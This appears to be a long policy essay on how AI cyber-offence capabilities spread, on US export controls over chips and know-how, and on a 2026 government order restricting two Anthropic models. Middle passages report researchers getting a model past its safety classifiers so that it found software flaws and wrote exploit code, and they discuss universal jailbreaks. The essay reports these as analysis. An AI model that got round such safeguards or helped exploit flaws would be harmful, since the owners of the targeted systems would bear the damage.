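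AISI warned against drawing conclusions from these results about any other ability, and tests of GLM-5.2 support this warning. CAISI found that the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on security, but overall it matched only GPT-5.2, from the previous December. It was therefore about four months behind on security and six months behind overall. AISI also said that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Kimi K3 finished the 32 steps within weeks of that statement, though only once.

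### The argument in three premises

The claim that capability spreads regardless usually rests on three premises:

1. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls every year.
2. Methods leak from the laboratories that invent them.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after the developer has published them.

The argument is that if all three are true, a great many actors will gain the capabilities of the leading models, and neither governments nor laboratories can prevent it.

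There is good evidence that costs fall. AISI compared the prices of two models on short tasks that both solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later, cost 28 cents. These are advertised prices, which a company can set below its costs, and V4 Pro was the weaker model on long attacks. Even so, pricing policy alone is unlikely to explain a 45-fold difference.

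Methods also leak through staff who change employers, published reports and copied outputs. Competitors could not easily have collected Mythos Preview's answers, because Anthropic restricted it to selected organisations. They may have learned instead from GPT-5.5, which had also finished the 32 steps. US agencies accuse Z.ai of distilling that model. But OpenAI's timing suggests that a laboratory may not need a leak.

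As AISI says, publishing a model's weights permanently ends the developer's ability to monitor users, fix safeguards or withdraw the model, but this matters only once a developer decides to publish. The journalists Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in the autumn of 2026 Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without its weights, while Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of theirs before release. In October, China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks.

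DeepSeek has since said it may stop publishing the weights of models at the frontier of a risk such as cybercrime unless its own analysis shows a margin of safety. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* describes this as a break with the company's earlier practice.

"Regardless" is therefore too strong, because the fastest route by which capability spreads depends on the choices of perhaps half a dozen companies and on governments that can overrule them. But the argument holds if even one of those companies publishes. GLM-5.3 is already out, and Alibaba and Tencent can't undo that by holding back later.

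### A hundredfold fall in cost

If nobody published weights, others would have to train their own model, and the falling cost of training would determine when they could afford to. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and a would-be follower has $10 million. The cost must fall by a factor of 100, which takes ln 100 / ln *r* years if it falls by a factor of *r* each year.

A threefold yearly fall is close to Epoch AI's estimate for the years up to 2023. Meta's cheaper replication of GPT-3 implies a similar fall of about 2.8 times a year. A sixfold fall assumes that methods improve threefold each year and that the price of compute halves each year, which is faster than chips have usually improved.

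Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reports the highest rates, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For several levels of performance on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each level with the least training compute. The compute required fell by a factor of 16 or 60 a year, depending on how he combined the levels. He presented this as a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. Later models could learn from the outputs of stronger ones, so the figures describe how fast followers catch up, which may be much faster than anyone invents better methods.

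Missing know-how can lengthen these times because people need time to learn and waste compute until they have. The last two columns of the table show the times if a team needs another year to learn after it can afford the training, and if it needs no extra year but uses twice as much compute as an expert team.

| Yearly fall in cost | $1 billion to $10 million | With a further year of learning | With twice the compute |
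|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 5.2 years | 4.8 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |

Wasted compute delays a team less when prices fall faster. Using twice as much compute adds almost eight months at the slowest rate of decline and two months at the fastest. A year spent learning adds a year at any rate, which lengthens the wait by a quarter in the slowest case and nearly doubles it in the fastest. A year is plausible, since South Korea's Motif took about that long to work up to its largest model. But Motif learned on small models that cost little to train. If a team practises this way while it waits for costs to fall, only the longer of the two delays counts. Missing skill is therefore a serious delay mainly for teams that start learning only once they have enough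 money.

The Chinese models lagged by less than any figure in the table, but Moonshot and Z.ai were not starting from nothing with $10 million. Most other people never had to train a model, because Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion weights, which at one byte each take up less than a third of the memory of one rented H200 server. For these users, publication reduced the cost of the capability from that of a training run to that of renting a server.

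### Reaching a level, catching the leaders, matching their scale

People who say that capability spreads regardless may be making any of three claims, and the evidence supports them very unequally.

The best-supported claim is that any fixed level of ability spreads eventually. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 could very nearly do by September what Mythos Preview could do in April. Even if every Chinese developer had kept its weights private, falling training costs would have let far more companies build a similar model in the following years. A government could delay this by restricting chips, but it would have to restrict smaller and smaller quantities as training became cheaper.

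Greater efficiency does not necessarily let followers catch up with the leaders. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every actor gets better performance for its money. If methods become three times as efficient, $10 million buys what $30 million did before, but $1 billion also buys what $3 billion did. The richer developer still has a hundred times as much to spend, and can use it to discover new abilities first.

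That is roughly what has happened since April. On 1 December AISI published results from a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which has modern security software and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, another recent OpenAI model, failed every time. The test had no human defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, the results showed the leading models ahead again, just as open models had begun to finish the earlier test.

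A lag that is shorter in months, like those of 2026, can still mean a wider gap in ability if the leading models are improving faster. AISI estimated in February that the length of security task a leading model could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks between a third and a half as long as the leader can. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lag would reduce that to between a fifth and two-fifths. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the earlier trend, so the leaders may have been pulling ahead in ability even while the lag in months was shrinking.

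The gap does close on a task with a ceiling, such as the 32 steps, once every model can finish it every time. Some harmful uses may be like this, if modest skill is enough. Criminals already use models that are not the best. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

The third claim, that everyone will be able to use an ability at the same scale, is the weakest. AISI estimates that one attempt at the 32-step attack with GLM-5.2, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46. At that price, $10,000 would pay for about 217 attempts and $100 million for more than 2 million. The same difference in scale applies to defenders searching their own software.

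Using more compute also makes the same model more capable. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. AISI likewise found that Mythos Preview was still improving at the test limit of 100 million tokens. Two groups with the same weights can therefore have quite different capabilities if one has more chips.

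### What to do about it

Some people conclude that American restrictions are pointless because China will catch up anyway. In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip export controls a failure, partly because they had encouraged Chinese competitors. Nvidia loses sales because of the controls, but many people with no financial stake agree with him. Others doubt that China is catching up. Pukar Hamal, who runs a security company, told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that China lacks the most advanced chips and the data to build a competitive frontier model.

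The measured lags fit neither position well. Chinese developers have repeatedly matched a given American model within months despite the controls, but AISI's tests have always found a closed model in the lead. Chinese developers have also used American chips and copied outputs, and the lag might be longer without them, so it is weak evidence of what would happen "anyway".

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang want governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they restrict fissile material. Governments would track advanced chips, and laboratories would guard their weights and build safeguards into their models. The plan does not require holding back China, and depends partly on China sharing this interest, as Beijing's proposed export ban suggests it may. GLM-5.3 poses a problem because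 a rogue actor who can download one strong model does not need to steal another. The plan is more likely to work for capabilities that no developer has yet published, and for limiting how many copies of a model a rogue actor can run, since running many copies takes chips.

According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai defended its release by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams need strong defensive tools too, and should not depend on a few companies' closed models. It had also published a record of 2,436 flaws it had found in 269 open-source projects. AISI grants that open models have real benefits. Users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them, and rely on them not to change, and some of AISI's own safety research needs access to weights.

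Critics reply that a developer cannot enforce its safeguards once other people can alter the model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 with a public warning about open models that are near the state of the art in security. OpenAI sells access to closed models and Z.ai gains users by publishing, so neither is neutral. If the ability will spread within months anyway, Z.ai's argument is fairly strong, because restricted access leaves out defenders who were not selected. The argument is weaker if, as the recent decisions in China suggest, other developers would have held back.

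Helen Toner accepts that capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she argues that preventing this permanently would require ever more intrusive control over ever cheaper computing, and that society should use the delay before it spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to prepare. AISI similarly describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time. On this view, missing know-how is valuable even if it never stops anyone, because slowing followers down gives society more time to adapt.

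Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview first, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The defenders had less than five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Axios noted that security researchers were also finding many of the same flaws without Mythos, so some of that work might have happened anyway.

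The next buffer may be no longer than the last. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to have abilities like GPT-6 Astra's during 2027, assuming a lag of four to six months. It advises organisations to repair known flaws within hours instead of days, treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and replace internet-facing systems that they cannot patch or monitor. An organisation that needs a year to replace those systems would still be exposed when such models arrived.

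## The 2022 ban on Americans helping Chinese chip makers

A government that wants more time to prepare can try to stop skilled people from helping other countries and companies catch up. The United States has two legal tools for this. One restricts what a US person may do for certain foreign programmes, even if that person transfers nothing on a control list. The other, the deemed export rule, treats revealing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. In October 2022 the government used the first against China's chip industry.

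### What Americans may not support

Both tools are part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces. Section 744.6, which restricts US persons, began as a rule about weapons. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on certain activities of U.S. persons* (2011) covered nuclear explosives, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. In March 2021 the government widened the section to also cover the military intelligence services of China, Russia and several other countries, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't Forget Expansion Under US Export Controls of Restrictions on US Persons*.

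US persons include US citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals such as refugees, wherever they live. The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Update on Restrictions on U.S. Persons Activities Under the Biden Administration* explains that the term also covers companies registered in the United States, including their foreign branches.

The current version, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, defines "support" to include moving goods between two foreign countries and "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist a forbidden programme. Without a licence, an American engineer who knowingly works on an Iranian missile breaks the law even if every part and drawing is Iranian. Few other export controls come this close to regulating tacit know-how, because the engineer need not hand over a document or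 a machine.

### What counts as telling a foreigner

The deemed export rule applies inside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a release happens when a foreign person learns controlled technology or source code by inspecting something or through a spoken or written exchange. A factory tour or a conversation at a whiteboard can therefore be an export. Giving a foreign colleague a compiled program to run is not a deemed export, because the rule covers source code, which people can read, but not compiled code.

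The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If an Indian becomes British, for example, telling that person something counts as an export to Britain, even if the person keeps Indian citizenship, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The separate rules for military technology are stricter and count every citizenship the person has ever held, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*.

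The deemed export rule does not apply to green-card holders or refugees, who are US persons. Once a foreign researcher gets a green card, colleagues no longer need a licence to show the researcher controlled technology, but section 744.6 begins to limit what the researcher may do for others, even after leaving the country.

The regulations do not cover published information, which includes anything posted online for everyone to read, presented at an open conference, or submitted to a journal for publication. They also exempt the results of fundamental research, which is research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. If a company decides to keep a result to itself, the exemption ends, but the company may still not need a licence to share it. That depends on whether the technology is on the Commerce Control List, where it is going and who will use it.

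### The rule of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) is best known for restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. It also used section 744.6 to stop Americans from helping Chinese plants install and repair machines that US export law did not cover, such as some foreign-made ones.

The 2018 law behind the ban lets the government control what US persons do in connection with weapons of mass destruction, missiles and foreign military intelligence. Chip making is not on that list, so the bureau had to link it to weapons. It argued that advanced chips help in modelling nuclear explosions and missile flight, and that China deliberately mixes its civilian and military industries, so an outsider cannot tell which chips will serve which purpose. It therefore notified all US persons that helping to develop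 or produce advanced chips in China could amount to supporting weapons programmes and needed a licence, even if they did not know where the chips would end up.

"Advanced" meant memory chips above set limits and logic chips, which do calculations, of the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or newer (smaller numbers are newer). The clause on US persons took effect on 12 October, five days after the bureau announced it. Officials would presume against granting a licence unless the plant belonged to an American or allied company.

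The bureau expected the main clause on US persons to add only five licence applications a year, compared with 1,600 for the new controls on chips. It evidently thought most people would stop work rather than apply.

The bureau did not extend its new licence requirement for advanced chips, and the technology behind them, to deemed exports. A Chinese citizen could therefore go on designing such chips in California without a new licence. The bureau presumably made this exception because American chip companies depend on such engineers.

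### Who stopped work

Equipment makers reacted within days. TechNews, a Taiwanese site quoted by Asia Times, reported that American engineers from KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron had begun leaving Chinese plants that weekend. The Dutch company ASML, the leading maker of the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it studied the rule. Companies like these have reason to comply before anyone is prosecuted, because they could lose licences and American sales.

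People who worked for Chinese companies faced a harder choice. Gordon (2022), in *Biden's chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China's semiconductor firms*, thought the rule might force hundreds of executives to choose between their citizenship and their jobs. Jeong's *What about US export controls* reported that the Wall Street Journal had searched company filings and found 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies. Almost all had first spent years in Silicon Valley, according to Mezha. The 43 included the founders of AMEC and ACM Research, which make chip-making equipment.

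There is no public count of how many Americans left the industry or gave up their citizenship. TechSpot's *US is allowing some Americans to continue working for Chinese semiconductor companies* mentioned reports of people doing both, but concluded that the rule would affect fewer people than first feared. At least one prominent founder, AMEC's Gerald Yin, seems to have given up his American citizenship to stay with his company. AMEC's annual report for 2024 listed him as a Chinese national, whereas earlier reports had listed him as American.

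One reason for the smaller effect is that the chip clauses, unlike the weapons clauses, do not cover employment in general. They apply to people who authorise or make deliveries to a restricted plant, or who service its equipment. They exclude clerical work and anything not directly related to providing or servicing specific items. An American who manages a plant's finances can therefore stay. An engineer who improves the plant's manufacturing recipe is harder to classify. Technology counts as an item, so bringing in another company's process could need a licence. Working out a better recipe on the spot does not obviously involve delivering or servicing anything, so the rule may be weakest where the know-how is most tacit.

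The bureau has amended the section on five dates since October 2022, most recently in January 2025. The chip controls became stricter overall, as Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes, and the clauses on people now cover plants in Macau and in other countries under US arms embargoes. But the bureau also exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or an allied country, unless a Chinese company owns a majority of their employer. The section therefore no longer stops an American employed by ASML or Tokyo Electron from servicing a Chinese plant, although other controls still restrict the machines and parts. It now mainly restricts Americans who work for Chinese companies.

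### Liang Mong-song and SMIC

The most important known transfer of chip-making skill to China happened before the ban. Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer, spent 17 years at TSMC, the world's leading contract chip maker. He then went to Samsung, and TSMC sued him. The court barred him from working there until the end of 2015. In October 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker.

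SMIC was then having trouble with 28 nanometre chips. It began producing 14 nanometre chips in late 2019, and Liang wrote in December 2020 that his team had finished developing a 7 nanometre process. In 2022 TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a 7 nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that had been on sale since the previous year. TechInsights thought the design closely resembled TSMC's. In August 2023, less than eleven months after the American rule, Huawei released a phone with a 7 nanometre processor made by SMIC.

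The rule could hardly have prevented this, since SMIC had hired Liang five years earlier and he does not appear to be a US person. The phone shows that SMIC could keep making such chips after American engineers withdrew. The withdrawal may still have hurt SMIC, which might otherwise have made more chips or made them more cheaply. The case also does not prove that Liang made the difference on his own, since SMIC already had foreign machines and thousands of engineers. As with Meta's recruits, an experienced newcomer joined an organisation that could use what he knew.

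SMIC's main remaining problem was that it had no extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. ASML is the only company that makes them commercially, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

### The lithography prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine by early 2025. Former ASML engineers had reverse-engineered ASML's designs, according to two people who knew the project. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

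The same people said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. China began recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019 and offered them signing bonuses of at least 3 million yuan (about $420,000). The project favoured Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, because they knew sensitive details and had fewer professional ties to worry about. One recruit received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using false names.

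The project was also documenting the know-how. About 100 recent graduates took apart and reassembled lithography parts while a camera at each desk filmed the work. Anyone who reassembled a part successfully got a bonus. If this works, the project will need the veterans less with each part it documents.

Section 744.6 would not have stopped most of these recruits, since Chinese-born engineers who worked for a Dutch company are unlikely to be US persons. Other protections were also weak, because European privacy law limits ASML's ability to track former staff and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 ASML won $845 million from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets, but he declared bankruptcy and has continued to work in Beijing.

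The veterans did not bring everything the project needed. The prototype lags behind ASML's machines largely because the researchers cannot get mirrors like those made by the German company Zeiss, which take months to produce. Zeiss, not ASML, has the skill to make them. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that even China's leading deep-ultraviolet machine, an older type, uses Zeiss lenses that are sold only to ASML. The Shenzhen team also relies on second-hand ASML parts and restricted components from Japan.

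The 2026 evidence suggests that hiring shortened the work but did not finish it. A state-backed group in Shanghai under Lin Nan, who returned from ASML in 2021, has built a light source that avoids ASML's method and patents, according to Xataka's *No es trampa, es ingeniería*. It fires a smaller, solid-state laser at solid tin, while ASML's fires carbon dioxide lasers at falling tin droplets. A start-up founded by Tsinghua University alumni has shown a 15-watt light source, which Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts three to five years from commercial use. ASML's early production machines had 125 to 150 watts, which was too little for mass production. The start-up's figure was also probably measured nearer the source, before the optics lose some of the light. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reached the same conclusion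 about the industry as a whole.

ASML took 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to chips on sale. If the Chinese project makes chips in 2030, it will have completed the same stage in about five years. Some of the time saved would be due to the engineers, and some to old parts and the knowledge that the machine can work. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has raised with ASML the possibility that one of its EUV machines reached China. If one did, the engineers would deserve less of the credit.

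### The May 2025 statement on AI training

The Bureau of Industry and Security has already suggested that section 744.6 can apply to AI. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (13 May 2025) lists activities that may need a licence. They include any service or employment by a US person who knows the work may assist the training of AI models for a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

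All the restrictions in the statement apply only if the person knows that someone will use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. In 2022 the bureau removed the equivalent condition for advanced chips, but it has not done so for AI. An American who joins a Chinese laboratory such as DeepSeek to build an ordinary chatbot therefore probably needs no licence.

The statement still has some force. The controls behind it also cover activities that involve no listed item, as A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule rescinded* notes. The bureau warned foreign companies that it might put them on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named organisations, even if they had broken no rule. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) interprets this as a threat to punish parties that committed no violation. A cautious company might therefore refuse work that the law allows.

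The statement's current status is less clear than that of the regulations. It is guidance, which the bureau can change without amending any rule, and by August 2026 the bureau had not written it into section 744.6. The regulations also do not always match what the bureau enforces. In August 2026 they still contained a January 2025 rule on AI model weights, although the bureau had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the wider package that included it. Guidance in June 2026 confirmed that the older chip controls had survived that announcement, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Withdrawing the 2025 statement would legalise little, because the ban on knowingly supporting weapons programmes or Chinese military intelligence would remain.

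### Could the ban work for AI?

The table sets out how the two tools apply to different people now.

| Person | Advanced chip plant in China | Training a model for a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| American working for a Chinese company | Needs a licence to authorise or make deliveries, or to service equipment | Needs a licence if aware of a weapons or military-intelligence use |
| American working for a US or allied company | Exempt from the chip clauses | Needs a licence if aware of such a use |
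| Chinese citizen in a US company, without a green card | Employer may need a licence to share controlled technology | Employer rarely needs one, since few training methods are listed |
| Other foreigner working abroad | Section 744.6 does not apply | Section 744.6 does not apply |

The government could drop the knowledge condition for AI, as it did for chips, but an AI ban would be harder to enforce than the chip ban. Chip plants are few and large, and their machines need regular servicing by the companies that built them. When those companies pulled out their engineers, the effect was immediate. A team training a model can rent servers in Malaysia, as four Chinese engineers did in 2025, and get advice by video call. Stopping companies that rent out chips or supply training data, the closest equivalents to the equipment makers, from serving Chinese laboratories would be easier than policing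 individuals, but it would mainly restrict compute and data.

Much of the know-how also falls outside both tools. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, and American engineers contribute to the public software that runs Chinese models. The regulations cover unpublished methods, but most training methods are not on the control list, and some can be described in a few sentences. In a June 2026 licence order, the government applied the deemed export rule to two Anthropic models, but to add the methods behind such models to the control list, it would have to describe them precisely enough for employers to recognise them.

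A further obstacle is that many leading AI researchers are not US persons, though nobody has published a reliable count. Section 744.6 does not cover a British or Chinese citizen who moves from London to Beijing, just as it does not cover ASML's retired engineers. A strict ban could also lead a Chinese-born researcher in California to decline a green card to avoid it, or to go home earlier than planned. American laboratories would lose that person's skill, possibly to a Chinese competitor.

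The Entity List is an existing, narrower approach. Listing a company can require a licence to share any American technology with it, including unpublished methods that are not on the control list. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. A researcher of any nationality would need a licence to give Zhipu an American laboratory's secret training method. But the government would have to prove that the researcher had passed on that particular method, which would be as hard for it as for a former employer.

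## The June 2026 licence order on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's AI models, and the order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. By contrast, when the department restricted advanced chips in October 2022, it let foreign engineers in American companies keep working with the technology.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, which anyone could use, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite the classifiers and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned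 of the researchers' report.

Anthropic received an export control order on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order was a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It required Anthropic to have a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or "to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

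Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5. On paper, Anthropic's foreign staff could therefore use Mythos 5, the less protected version, without a licence, but not Fable 5, the safer one. Lutnick was apparently approving known recipients, whereas Fable 5 was meant for the public.

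The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about ways around those safeguards, and computing power for testing. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

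### The stated reasons and the evidence

Lutnick acted because officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Lutnick did not say which intelligence uses he had in mind. According to Axios, the administration also thought that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's concerns seriously.

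Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed nothing that other models could not do. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but it named the models, so others could repeat the test. If the result is right, a foreign intelligence service would have gained nothing from this bypass.

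Someone might still find a better bypass. Anthropic expects people to eventually discover universal jailbreaks, which unlock a broad range of forbidden abilities at once. It argued that several layers of defence made this risk acceptable, and that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

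A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Anthropic and the government were already in dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. It is unclear from the letters whether this dispute affected the decision.

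### No review by other departments

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly often to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and national security. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

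Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Kessler said letters of this kind do not require their formal approval. He denied that a phone call had prompted the order and said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making major policy through private letters instead of public rules that bind everyone equally.

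Kessler pointed to an executive order of 2 June that asks companies to volunteer models for government testing before release. He added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not volunteer. Companies may not regard the testing as voluntary after seeing a competitor lose its newest product overnight.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other, section 744.22 of the export regulations, concerns military intelligence in named countries, including China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), no earlier order had used these grounds to restrict every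 foreign person.

The order's weakest point was its treatment of access as an export. As Reddie (2026) pointed out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Anthropic's weights stayed in the United States and only the ability to use them crossed borders. The deemed export rule requires a release of technology or source code, but a user of Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights, the design or the code. The bureau had said in three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power.

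The government could reply that users can distil a model from its answers, so enough answers amount to a release of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with compiled programs, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though a skilled person can work backwards from one to something like its source code. A narrower theory is that some individual answers are controlled technology because they are needed to make a controlled item. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and identified no such items.

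The government's case is stronger for employees who handle the weights themselves, because access to weights is probably a release of technology, according to the Harvard essay. The order was therefore easiest to defend legally where it did the most damage to the company's own work.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew it a week later, which probably left the court with little to decide.

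### What the order did to know-how

The order restricted the use of two models but not the know-how of Anthropic's researchers. Few training methods are on the control list, so a Chinese citizen at Anthropic could still discuss most of them with colleagues. The same person could also resign and take the skill to another company. The order was a poor way to keep know-how in the United States, because it stopped people who already knew how the models worked from using them.

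The order did interfere with the practice through which developers maintain and extend their skill. Developers learn what is wrong with a model partly by using it. The SmolLM3 team, for example, discovered by talking to its model that the team's software had deleted the system messages. Anthropic had doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before the launch. Until 30 June, any foreign nationals among them would have needed a licence to test Fable 5, the model whose safeguards the government wanted improved.

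Eighteen days is too short for anyone's skill to fade, and the department never had to decide how to treat a permanent restriction. A laboratory under a lasting order would have to divide its teams by nationality or move foreign researchers to older models. Those researchers would soon fall behind their colleagues, and the colleagues would lose their help.

Customers faced the same problem on a smaller scale. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find out which internal tools sent requests to the two models and which foreign employees, contractors or affiliates could use those tools, even indirectly.

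### Excluding foreign staff or vetting them

The idea of excluding foreign staff predates the licence order. The Information reported that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American laboratories from frontier models, and that companies' objections kept the idea out of the 2 June executive order. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) summarises that report and makes the fullest case for vetting foreign staff instead of excluding them.

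A ban would be simple to apply, and no company would have to judge anyone's loyalty. A laboratory employee can do more harm than a customer, because internal models are usually more capable and less restricted than public ones. Someone testing whether an unreleased model can help make a weapon might receive controlled information just by doing the job.

The harm would be very great. The laboratories do not publish figures on their own staff, but Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. An order like Lutnick's would affect fewer people than this suggests, because many of these researchers have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the law treats as US persons, and some are Americans who studied abroad. But even researchers with green cards might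 reconsider their plans if they saw colleagues shut out.

China recruits such people, including some with no ties to the country. Researchers who left would take unwritten skill with them and could use it wherever they had enough chips. A brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours a restrained foreign policy, argues that excluding people by nationality would speed up China's effort to develop its own capacity. Meta and the Chinese chip maker SMIC both improved soon after hiring experienced people, which supports the part of this argument about skill. Their cases don't show how many researchers would leave, and a researcher barred in California could go to London or Toronto instead of China.

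Defence and chip companies have long handled the problem with technology control plans, which set out who may see controlled material and under what conditions. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* proposes checks that get stricter as access becomes more sensitive:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government blacklists.
- People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would face questions about travel, foreign contacts and business ties.
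- The few who could move the weights or switch off safeguards would face continuous checks like those for government security clearances.

Laboratories would also record what employees ask internal models and what the models reply, because a model can produce controlled information that is not in any file.

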